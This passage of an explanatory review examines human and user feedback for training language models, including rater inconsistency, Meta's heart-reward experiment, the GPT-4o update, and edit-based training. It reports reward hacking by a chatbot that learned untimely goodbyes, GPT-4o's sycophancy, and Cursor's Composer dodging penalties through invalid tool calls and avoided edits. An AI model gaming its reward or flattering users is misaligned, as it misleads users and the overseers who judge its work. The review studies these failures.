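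The 18.6% shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. A rater who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could by itself make consistent raters look stricter. Scoring is also a harder test of consistency than the comparisons used in most preference training, because a rater whose scores drift can still pick the same winner each time. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves a reward model.

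In an experiment by Wu (2026), reported in *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 people chose the better of two answers and then explained their choice. On four trials each, the explanation page showed them the answer they had rejected and told them they had picked it. They failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps, and some praised specific details of the answer they had rejected. This suggests that many choices are weakly held and that a rater's written reasons are a poor check on them. It does not mean that 91% of labels are wrong, since the original choices may still have been sound.

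Wu also trained reward models on data after deliberately reversing a known share of the labels. Reversing 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who monitored accuracy would probably not notice. Reversing 16% halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this kind of shrinkage. If an answer leads by 3, reversing 16% of the labels reduces its fitted lead to about 1.4, but it still ranks first. Errors did much more damage when Wu concentrated them in close comparisons, where people are least sure of their choice.

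### When experts disagree

Hiring experts removes some of these errors, but experts may not share a standard. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers from four language models to invented mental-health messages. After a 90-minute session practising the scales together, they scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

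The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. Agreement on the eight qualities ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Disagreement was especially high for answers about suicide, self-harm and hallucinations, and lowest for answers about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

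The lowest figure was for whether an answer made the limits of an AI system clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 because they did not explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another accepted answers that suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. In 163 of the 170 cases where the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2, so averaging their scores produces a 3, which matches neither one's judgment.

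In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. One looked first for anything that could hurt the user. Another worried that a safe but cold answer would make the person close the chat and never try again. The third stressed cultural context. More careful labelling would not settle these differences, and training a reward model on the pooled scores would hide them.

Three people are too few to show how psychiatrists in general would rate these answers. The intraclass correlation also counts differences in strictness as disagreement. Having raters compare answers instead of scoring them would remove that source of disagreement, since a strict rater and a lenient one can prefer the same answer. It would not help much with a rater who gives nearly every answer the same score.

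### Giving raters help

The simplest remedy is to ask more people. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people research online whether 1,918 sentences from a Gemini model's answers were factually accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. The majority verdict of about five or six raters per sentence was right 80.6% of the time, at several times the cost.

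An AI fact-checker with a search engine did better than either, at 87.7%. On the 280 sentences where it had low confidence, it got only 60.5% right, while the human majority got 71.3%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when the raters could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found.

When the raters saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence along with the evidence, they relied on the AI too much. As they improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate.

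A larger study in October 2026 was less encouraging. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, signs of deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. Without help, the majority verdict was right 62.5% of the time. The figure was 61.7% when raters saw three possible answers from an AI, each with a short justification, and 64.5% when an AI divided the task into smaller questions, most of which it had already answered.

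Overall accuracy changed little, but it fell sharply on items that the AI model got wrong. With the three suggested answers, accuracy on those items fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, while accuracy on items that the model got right by itself rose by 7.3 points. Because the model was right on 65.3% of items, the gain added about 4.8 points to overall accuracy and the loss subtracted about 5.6. With the divided task, accuracy on items that the model got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Shi and colleagues warn that they did not design these comparisons to isolate the effect of assistance, and they tested each method with a different AI model.

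People recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, but only 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of assistance. For an operator, this drop matters more than the average result. An AI checker adds least when its user misses the same errors it does, and a reward model trained on preference labels collected this way would learn to miss them too.

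## Live tests and a failure in chat products

Hired raters judge answers to other people's questions, often under time pressure. A company with a chat product can also collect reactions from its users, who know what they wanted and sometimes find out later whether the answer worked. Users haven't read the company's labelling guidelines, so they don't share its idea of a good answer, but they also haven't been told to check facts.

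Labellers must choose between two answers to the same prompt, whereas users usually see only one answer and most often don't react to it. Their lack of reaction is hard to interpret because satisfied and annoyed users both close the window. The few who react choose to do so, and they may differ from other users.

Some users also give feedback in their next message, by complaining or rephrasing the question. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tried to use the content of such messages to improve models. This helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) attributes part of this result to how researchers measure improvement. In its experiments, revisions made with feedback fixed the targeted problem significantly more often than revisions made without it, but a model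 judge often failed to recognise the corrected answer.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can press and hold a message to add a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these hearts as a reward and tested the resulting models on live traffic.

They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. An extra 10 percentage points of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who enjoy a chatbot may both send hearts and come back.

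The reward model trained on a million conversations, of which 100,000 ended in a message with a heart. At a rate of 0.1%, it takes about 100 million messages to find that many. Bradley–Terry needs two answers to the same prompt, so the researchers trained a classifier instead. It reads up to ten turns of conversation and the chatbot's reply, and predicts the probability p of a heart. The loss is

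−log p if the user gave a heart, and −log(1 − p) if not.

In a side experiment on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, the researchers kept only one answer from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on full pairs.

Given one message with a heart and one without, the heart model scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier chat models also correlated very strongly (0.95) with the changes in hearts in Meta's earlier user tests of those models. But it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals. Han and colleagues expected it to be useful only for tone and style.

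They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three weighted a helpfulness reward at 0.7 and a safety reward at 0.3, both learned from annotators' comparisons. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In each round, the model generated four answers to a prompt and was trained on the best one, with a KL penalty. Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

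| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies, approximately | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% in the moderate version and 28% in the aggressive one. The first figure is shaky because its 95% confidence interval, about 1% to 19%, was calculated as if every prompt were independent. Meta assigned whole users to each version, and one enthusiastic user can send many hearts, so the true interval is probably wider and may include zero. The interval for the 28% rise is roughly 19% to 37%, much further from zero.

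Han and colleagues report drops in helpfulness of 4% and 16%, but those percentages mean little because a Bradley–Terry reward has no natural zero. The 0.25 gap in reward between the baseline and the aggressive version is easier to interpret. If it were the same on every prompt, the helpfulness model would predict that annotators prefer the baseline 56% of the time. That loss is modest, but it makes the introduction's claim of "maintaining helpfulness and safety" somewhat overstated.

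### Saying goodbye

The replies hardly changed in length, but they became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Users often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The aggressive version learned to say goodbye, even at the wrong time. When one user greeted the chatbot, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When another typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time.

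This is reward hacking, but the goodbyes can explain only a little of the 28% increase. If a reply with "bye" earns twice the usual number of hearts, raising the share of such replies by 2.1 percentage points adds about 2% to total hearts. Most of the increase must come from something broader, probably the warmer tone. Both heart-trained versions also ended their replies with a question about half as often as the baseline. Some of those questions were filler, such as "How can I help you further?", so losing them isn't necessarily bad.

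The experiment did not measure whether users got what they came for. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where a warm reply may be most of what the user wants. Someone who needs a working spreadsheet formula has less reason to send a heart, and a warmer reply would not help them if the formula were still wrong.

Hearts could rise even if the model completed fewer tasks. The aggressive version earned about 280 extra hearts per million replies. If the share of replies that solved the user's problem had fallen by one percentage point, there would have been 10,000 more failures per million replies, and counting hearts would not have revealed them.

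### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night, its staff changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

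OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave more detail about the training.

OpenAI usually tests small changes to its training separately and then combines them into one update. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. According to the first explanation, OpenAI was already using such ratings to shape its models, so the separate reward was probably the new part.

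OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably added to the sycophancy. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

Changes that each look beneficial can do harm together. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.20 above a flattering one, and two new changes each shift the balance by 0.15 towards flattery. Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.05, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.10, so training starts to push the model towards flattery.

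### Why the tests did not stop it

OpenAI's offline tests of the new model generally looked good, but none of the tests required before a release tracked sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

The company also gave the model to a small number of users in a live trial, and they seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. But thumbs ratings were also part of the training reward. A model trained to get thumbs-up should get more of them whether or not its advice has improved, so that part of the trial was a poor independent check.

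Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh a few people's impressions against the update's good metrics. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, personality and other behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when live trials look good. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release, to explain known limitations when announcing updates, and to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. OpenAI did not report at the time how well these measures worked.

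### How a thumbs-up can reward the wrong thing

Another team at Meta looked more closely at why such ratings mislead. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for social chat with invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict thumbs-up and other reactions, and found several biases:

- Users often gave no reaction to an early clarifying question and then a thumbs-up to the final answer. The reward model learned to prefer long answers to questions, even when a question would have been more useful.
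- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common. The researchers connect this with ChatGPT's sycophancy.
- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, attracted a different ratio of positive to negative reactions from others. A reward model could predict reactions by recognising the type of conversation and ignoring the quality of the reply.
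- A user who was already happy before the last reply was more likely to react well to it, whatever it contained.

All four biases come from treating a reaction as a judgment of one message. Comparing two replies to the same conversation removes the last two, since both replies share a topic and a mood.

Nie and colleagues therefore kept annotators' comparisons as their main reward. They used predicted thumbs-up only to help choose among finished answers for supervised training, which limits how far the policy can optimize for predicted thumbs-up.

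Their twelfth version shows that using annotators' comparisons doesn't remove the danger of over-optimisation either. On users' prompts, it beat its predecessor by reward score 70.7% of the time, well above the 50–65% typical of successful versions. On prompts from internal testing, it won only 43.7% of the time. In a seven-day live test, use per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two scores, as a warning. The live test measured how much people used the product, and more use is a doubtful sign of success for an assistant that should save people time.

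### What the two cases establish about cause

In the heart experiment, Meta trained the three models identically except for one weight and randomly assigned users to them, so the results are good evidence that rewarding hearts caused the increase in hearts. One weakness, which more users would not fix, is that Han and colleagues tested only one trained model at each weight, and training runs with the same settings can differ somewhat by chance. But hearts and goodbyes both rose with the weight, and the training data explains why goodbyes would, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the pattern.

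OpenAI's rollback is fairly good evidence that the update as a whole caused the problem, because restoring the earlier version brought back more balanced answers. But OpenAI's reports can't establish whether the cause was the thumbs reward, the memory changes, the newer data or some combination. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and published no figures. To test this explanation, the company would need to train the same update without the thumbs reward and measure sycophancy in both versions.

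OpenAI's explanation is more believable given Meta's result and the laboratory evidence that people sometimes prefer agreement to correction. But a heart reaction is a different signal from a thumbs-up, and Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy. The incident is better evidence about release decisions, since it shows that a large developer could run offline tests, expert reviews and a live trial and still release a model that it withdrew within days. The live trial may well have measured users' preferences correctly, since they did like the model at first.

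### Live tests closer to the user's purpose

In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) tried to reward more than approval in a later test on Ash, a mental-health chatbot. They trained a model to predict 39 outcomes, such as whether a user would voice an insight, complain or return within a given number of days. They used a hand-weighted combination of 26 of these predictions as the reward.

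Zhu and colleagues first tested different rewards on simulated users. Rewarding only the user's agreement produced 95% of the gain in predicted return visits that the mix of rewards did. But the simulated users wrote shorter messages, reported fewer insights and expressed less distress. The researchers think these users were disclosing less rather than improving.

The researchers then tested the model trained on the mix against the existing one for three weeks, with about 6,700 users in each group. With the new model, the share of users who returned was 2.15 percentage points higher after one day and 2.60 points higher after seven. Users' messages, as labelled by language models, also showed more insight and more reports of constructive action. These measures are more informative than hearts, but they don't show that anyone's depression improved, which the researchers could not measure at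 this scale. The researchers also did not disclose which model they had started from, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from the new reward.

Advertising offers a cleaner comparison because clicks are close to what an advert is meant to achieve. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs from past adverts that differed only in their wording, and treated the version that drew more clicks as the preferred one. They then applied PPO to a model that had learned to write adverts by imitation. Over ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave each of 34,849 advertisers either the PPO model or the original. Advertisers with the PPO model had a 6.7% higher click-through rate (p = 0.03).

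This test isolates the effect of the reinforcement learning stage on clicks, which matter to the advertiser, although a misleading advert can also attract them. The researchers would have preferred to count purchases, but those were too rare. The task is also narrow, and each text has thousands of viewers, whereas most chatbot replies have one reader and no clicks to count.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* that people using a search assistant on RedNote, a Chinese social platform, had to search again 2.81% less often after it was trained with reinforcement learning. The reward came from rules and from model judges calibrated by experts, so the result provides little evidence about training on users' reactions.

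The most direct measure of task success comes from customer support. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B Qwen model on records of how operators handled cases. The model then suggested actions, and operators had to accept each important one or do something else. This feedback was plentiful, and it came from people responsible for the result. A second model learned from the feedback to predict which actions operators would accept, and the system carried out only those that scored high enough.

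In a live test with about 15,000 customers per group, operators spent an average of 139 seconds of active time per customer with the system, 39% less than the 227 seconds they spent working alone. Other operators rated how correctly cases had been resolved, without knowing which system had handled them, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. The system completed 45% of sessions by itself.

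The test compares the whole system with no automation, so it can't show how much the operators' feedback contributed, but an offline experiment gives some idea. Adding 40,000 corrections to the training examples trained the model to imitate what operators did in place of the suggestions they rejected. This raised accuracy on similar cases from 14.9% to 25.7%. Preference training on the same feedback brought no gain, which Borovkov and colleagues attribute partly to noisy rejections. They examined 9,370 rejections and estimated that 37% reflected an operator's personal preference or an optional step, so the suggested action had not necessarily been wrong.

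## Measurements of editing and correction work

Win rates and benchmark scores describe a model's output, not the work an operator does to get a usable result. That work can include writing the prompt, checking the output, editing it, and, if it cannot be fixed, redoing the task by hand or with a new prompt.

Suppose an operator spends 2 minutes prompting for each report and 5 minutes checking the draft. Suppose also that four drafts in five take 4 minutes to edit, and the rest are so poor that the operator writes the report by hand in 30 minutes. The average time per report is then 2 + 5 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 30 = 16.2 minutes. Halving the editing time would save 1.6 minutes, and halving the share of unusable drafts would save 2.6. Three extra minutes of checking, perhaps because the errors had become harder to see, would outweigh either saving.

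*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reports what people who use coding agents said had slowed them down. Of the 67 substantive answers, 49% described wrong or low-quality output, 21% prompting and steering, 18% checking, and 24% problems unrelated to the model, such as outages and credentials. Some answers named several causes, and the percentages don't show how many hours each kind of work took.

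### Edit distance and effort

Researchers usually measure editing by comparing the text before and after. The Levenshtein distance, which Vladimir Levenshtein published in 1965, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of characters, words or tokens that turns one text into the other. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) gives the example of changing "patient takes one aspirin daily" to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin", which takes five word edits. Researchers use this distance, often divided by the length of the output, to measure how much a person changed an output before using it.

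Edit distance does not measure the work of checking a draft. Yao and colleagues worked with medical notes that software had drafted from recorded consultations. In two cases the draft contained only the words "chest pain". One patient had confirmed having chest pain and the other had denied it, so the users inserted "Confirms" in one note and "Denies" in the other. Each edit added only one word but required knowing what the patient had said.

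Edit distance also exaggerates some kinds of work. Swapping two paragraphs of 100 words takes a few seconds with cut and paste, but the Levenshtein distance can be as high as 200 words. Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, propose a measure that treats a moved block as a small change. It uses LZ77, a compression algorithm that reads a text from left to right and cuts it into phrases, making each phrase the longest stretch that has already appeared. If S is the original text and T the edited one, the distance is

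d(S → T) = LZ(S | T) − LZ(S)

where LZ counts phrases and S | T is the two texts joined by a separator. Take "abcdef" as the original and "defabc" as the edited version. The Levenshtein distance is 6, the same as for replacing every letter. The original has six phrases, one for each new letter, and the edited version adds only two, "def" and "abc", plus one for the separator.

To test the measure, Devatine and Abraham had Claude 3 Sonnet answer 200 accounting questions in French. Four accounting experts each corrected all 200 answers, with a reference answer shown for each question, while software timed their edits. The compression distance correlated with editing time at 0.71, hardly better than Levenshtein's 0.68. But the experts could paste from the reference answer. When the researchers counted that answer as part of the original text, the correlation rose to 0.81 for the compression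 distance and fell to 0.59 for Levenshtein.

The advantage disappeared in data from five translators who had corrected machine translations with software that did not directly support moving blocks of text. Both measures correlated more strongly with the translators' keystrokes (0.82 to 0.91) than with their editing time (0.55 to 0.73), presumably because translators also read and think. The accounting experts also had the right answer in front of them. If an operator has to look up the answer, comparing two texts cannot measure the time that takes.

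### Whether preference training saves editing time

No published study appears to have timed how long operators take to make outputs fit to use, comparing outputs from the same model before and after its preference stage. The claim that RLHF reduces correction work is therefore mostly an inference from other results, such as InstructGPT's lower rate of invented content. With less invented content, operators have less to delete, but they still have to check just as much.

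The closest substitute is *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), in which people used four models for several tasks. Two were large base models, Davinci (the original GPT-3) and Jumbo. The other two, TextDavinci and the much smaller TextBabbage, were instruction-tuned, meaning OpenAI had trained them further to follow instructions. Instruction tuning can include supervised fine-tuning, preference training or both, and the study did not separate their effects.

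When people answered quiz questions with a model's help, those using the instruction-tuned TextDavinci sent 1.78 queries per question and got 69% right. Those using Davinci sent about one and a half times as many queries and got 48% right. Instruction tuning therefore probably reduced prompting and redoing. Davinci's users also had to learn how to phrase their queries. One found that typing "cancer is caused by" and letting the model finish the sentence worked better than asking what causes cancer.

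When people corrected the models' summaries, they changed TextDavinci's the least and TextBabbage's the most. Both models were instruction-tuned, so instruction tuning did not guarantee less editing. TextBabbage's summaries probably needed more correction because the model is small, though the test can't confirm this.

People also overestimated how much the models had helped. In a crossword test with 350 people, users rated each model's helpfulness out of 5:

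| Model | Helpfulness | Clues solved |
|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 3.14 | 53% |
| TextBabbage | 2.27 | 38% |
| Jumbo | 2.20 | 45% |
| Davinci | 1.92 | 46% |

TextBabbage's users solved the fewest crossword clues but found it more helpful than Davinci's users found Davinci. On one of the five puzzles, users of both instruction-tuned models did worse than users of the base models. The researchers suggest that fluent, confident misinformation can seem helpful. Crossword users have some protection because a wrong answer often won't fit the grid, but someone writing a report has no such check on a wrong figure.

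### Coding tools that learn from their users

Companies that make coding tools can see what happens to a model's output after it is produced. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a developer's next change and suggests it. The developer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company trained the model on developers' decisions about whether to accept suggestions.

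The simplified version of the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the developer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so the model earns the most reward by making no suggestion when the chance is below 25%. The actual reward function is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

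Each update's calculation is valid only for suggestions from the current model, so Cursor had to release each new version to users before it could train the next. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor handled over 400 million requests a day, so it had ample data.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before, whatever the old rate was, because 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. They also had fewer useless suggestions to read. For example, if developers had accepted 25% of the old model's suggestions, then for every 100 suggestions from the old model, the new one would make 79, of which developers would accept 32%, or about 25. Rejected suggestions would fall from 75 to about 54.

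Measuring only acceptance misses later corrections, because a developer can accept ten lines and then rewrite six. Cursor also tracked whether edits made by its coding agent, Composer, stayed in the code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports a test on live users in which edits persisted 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are small, and response delays also fell by 10.3%, which may have put some users in a better mood.

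Cursor's agent Composer found two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. One involved tool calls, which the agent makes to read files or run commands. The training software originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so the agent learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. For example, if success earns 1, failure earns −1 and the agent has a 20% chance of success, trying earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

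The other problem was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not lose points for code it didn't write. It learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, and its rate of editing fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward. Some of those questions would have been sensible, but each one means more prompting for the operator. Measuring how many edits survive would not have revealed the problem, because that leaves out the edits Composer avoided making.

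GitHub has also moved away from acceptance rates. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, focusing on acceptance can favour many short, simple suggestions. The company now also counts the characters that developers accept and keep. A new model for its Copilot assistant raised that count by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. Suggestions also appeared with 35% less delay. But GitHub had combined further training on code from nearly 10 million repositories with new supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the 20% can't be credited to any one of them. An early version of the reinforcement learning had filled the code with unnecessary comments, which would have given developers more to delete.

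All of these figures come from the companies, which published no sample sizes or margins of error. The feedback also differs from that used in RLHF. Cursor rewarded its models based on what developers did, not on labellers' comparisons of answers, and GitHub judged its new model partly by developers' behaviour. Unlike paid labellers, developers have a stake in whether the code works, but they can also miss errors, and an edit with an unnoticed bug still counts as retained.

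### Learning from corrections

A user who corrects a model's draft, for example by shortening an email and changing the greeting, also creates training data without any extra work. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) distinguish three uses for this data in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*.

- The edited email can be a demonstration for supervised fine-tuning.
- The two versions can be a preference pair for DPO, with the edited email preferred to the draft.
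- The edit distance can be a cost. Developers can train a model to predict it and then use reinforcement learning to lower it.

Imitating users' edits works well if users fix everything. Misra and colleagues assume that a user has a probability of at least γ of turning any draft into the best possible answer. They prove that the gap between the edited answers and the ideal ones is then at most 1 − γ times the gap for the drafts. If γ is 0.3, up to 70% of the original gap can remain, even in a model that imitates the edits perfectly. DPO can do better with partial edits because it learns the direction of the change. Under the researchers' assumptions about users, the pairs of drafts and edits follow the Bradley–Terry model, with lower expected edit cost in place of higher reward.

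In the experiment, an 8B Llama chat model wrote summaries and emails. A 32B Qwen model played the user and edited them to fit hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a respectful tone. A "strong" user applied every preference relevant to the document, and a "weak" user applied only some. After training, a strong user always did the final editing. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft.

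| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the theory predicts, supervised fine-tuning on summaries helped a lot when the edits were thorough but hardly at all when they were partial. DPO reduced the editing of emails by about a third, but one set of summaries needed more editing than with no training, at 1.08 changes per word of the draft. DPO's models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and although the researchers trimmed the repetition, it may still have increased the amount of editing. Training on both objectives worked by far the best for summaries but not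 for emails. The researchers did not test the third use, reinforcement learning on the amount of editing, because it was difficult to implement.

Edits can also improve a model's drafts without changing its parameters. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called CIPHER. After each substantial edit, a language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain it, such as "bullet points, brief". For a new document, the software finds the most similar earlier documents and adds their descriptions to the prompt. Over 200 rounds with GPT-4 simulating the user, this lowered the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails.

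The software had to match preferences to the kind of document. When it learned one description of a user's preferences for all documents, its summaries needed more editing than when it learned nothing, since a user who wants bullet points from an encyclopedia article may want a story from a news report.

The main weakness of both experiments is that their users were simulated by language models instructed to enforce a list of preferences. Real users may get tired, change their minds or accept a flawed email. Gao and colleagues did have three people edit 20 outputs. Their total edit distance averaged 211 for CIPHER's outputs and 98 for outputs from a model given the preferences in advance. But the researchers told these people which preferences to apply, and they edited no drafts from the version without learning, so the test can't show how much work CIPHER saves a person.

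The medical notes provide more realistic data because doctors and scribes corrected them for their own records. Yao and colleagues trained small models on these edits word by word, lowering the probability of words the user removed and raising the probability of words the user kept. In the context of the aspirin sentence, this would make "takes", "one" and "daily" less likely and "patient" and "aspirin" more likely. The method did better than DPO on the same edits. DPO compares whole answers, which may be an imprecise way to learn from a three-word change. The data came from only 10 physicians, and the researchers did not measure whether later notes took less time to correct.

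Translators have corrected machine output for decades, so their edits are plentiful. Berger, Exel and colleagues (*Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, 2024) trained a base model on 7,000 corrected English-to-German translations and 9,290 corrected English-to-Russian translations. They scored the results with XCOMET, an automatic measure of translation quality on which higher is better.

| Training | German | Russian |
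|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 65.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the corrected versions | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| Preference training alone | 97.2 | 72.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then preference training | 97.6 | 94.8 |
| The translators' own corrected versions | 97.0 | 93.8 |

In Russian, the base model often translated its instructions instead of the text. Preference training alone did little to fix this, because it can make the corrected version more probable than the uncorrected one while leaving both improbable. Supervised fine-tuning made good translations probable enough for the model to produce, and preference training then added 0.6 points in German and 1.2 in Russian.

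This is close to the missing experiment, since it compares the same model before and after a preference stage built from people's corrections. But no translator edited the new output. The final XCOMET scores are also higher than the scores for the translators' own work, so they can't show how much a translator would still want to change.

### What people still change in a draft

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people write texts in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. The participants wrote some texts alone, and for the others they listed the details and then edited a draft by an OpenAI model.

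Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, according to a model that compares writing styles, but the edited texts remained much closer to the language model's style than to the participants' unaided writing. Participants judged the edited texts as representative of their style as the ones they had written alone. They also reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts, although the language model had received their details.

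Participants found editing a draft somewhat less effortful and time-consuming than writing alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work that way in future. They reported the effort and time themselves, and the wedding vows were not for real use. The study also shows that a small edit does not prove that a draft was good, because people stop editing when they are satisfied, which can be well before the text sounds like them.

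For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024), 18 professional writers made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and other creative prose by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, and labelled each edit with the fault it corrected. The most common faults were awkward wording (28%), poor sentence structure (20%), unnecessary exposition (18%) and clichés (17%). The prompt had told the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language, so many of these edits corrected failures to follow an instruction.

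The writers typically took three hours to finish a batch of 25 paragraphs, or about seven minutes per paragraph of roughly 200 words. At that rate, a 2,000-word story would take over an hour. Ordinary editing might be faster, because these writers also had to label their edits and score each paragraph.

The three models, which are now old, needed similar kinds of correction, and the writers rated them about equally. Chakrabarty and colleagues link the redundant exposition to labellers' preference for longer answers. This is plausible because preference training can lengthen answers, but the study did not include versions of the models from before that training for comparison.

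The results also depend on the editor. When three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one made an average of 9.4 edits per paragraph and the other two made 6.0 and 6.3. Across all the paragraphs, edit distance correlated at only −0.31 with the quality score the writer gave the original. If a company measures its model by edit distance, the model could appear to improve just because a less demanding editor joined the team.

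### Time spent checking code

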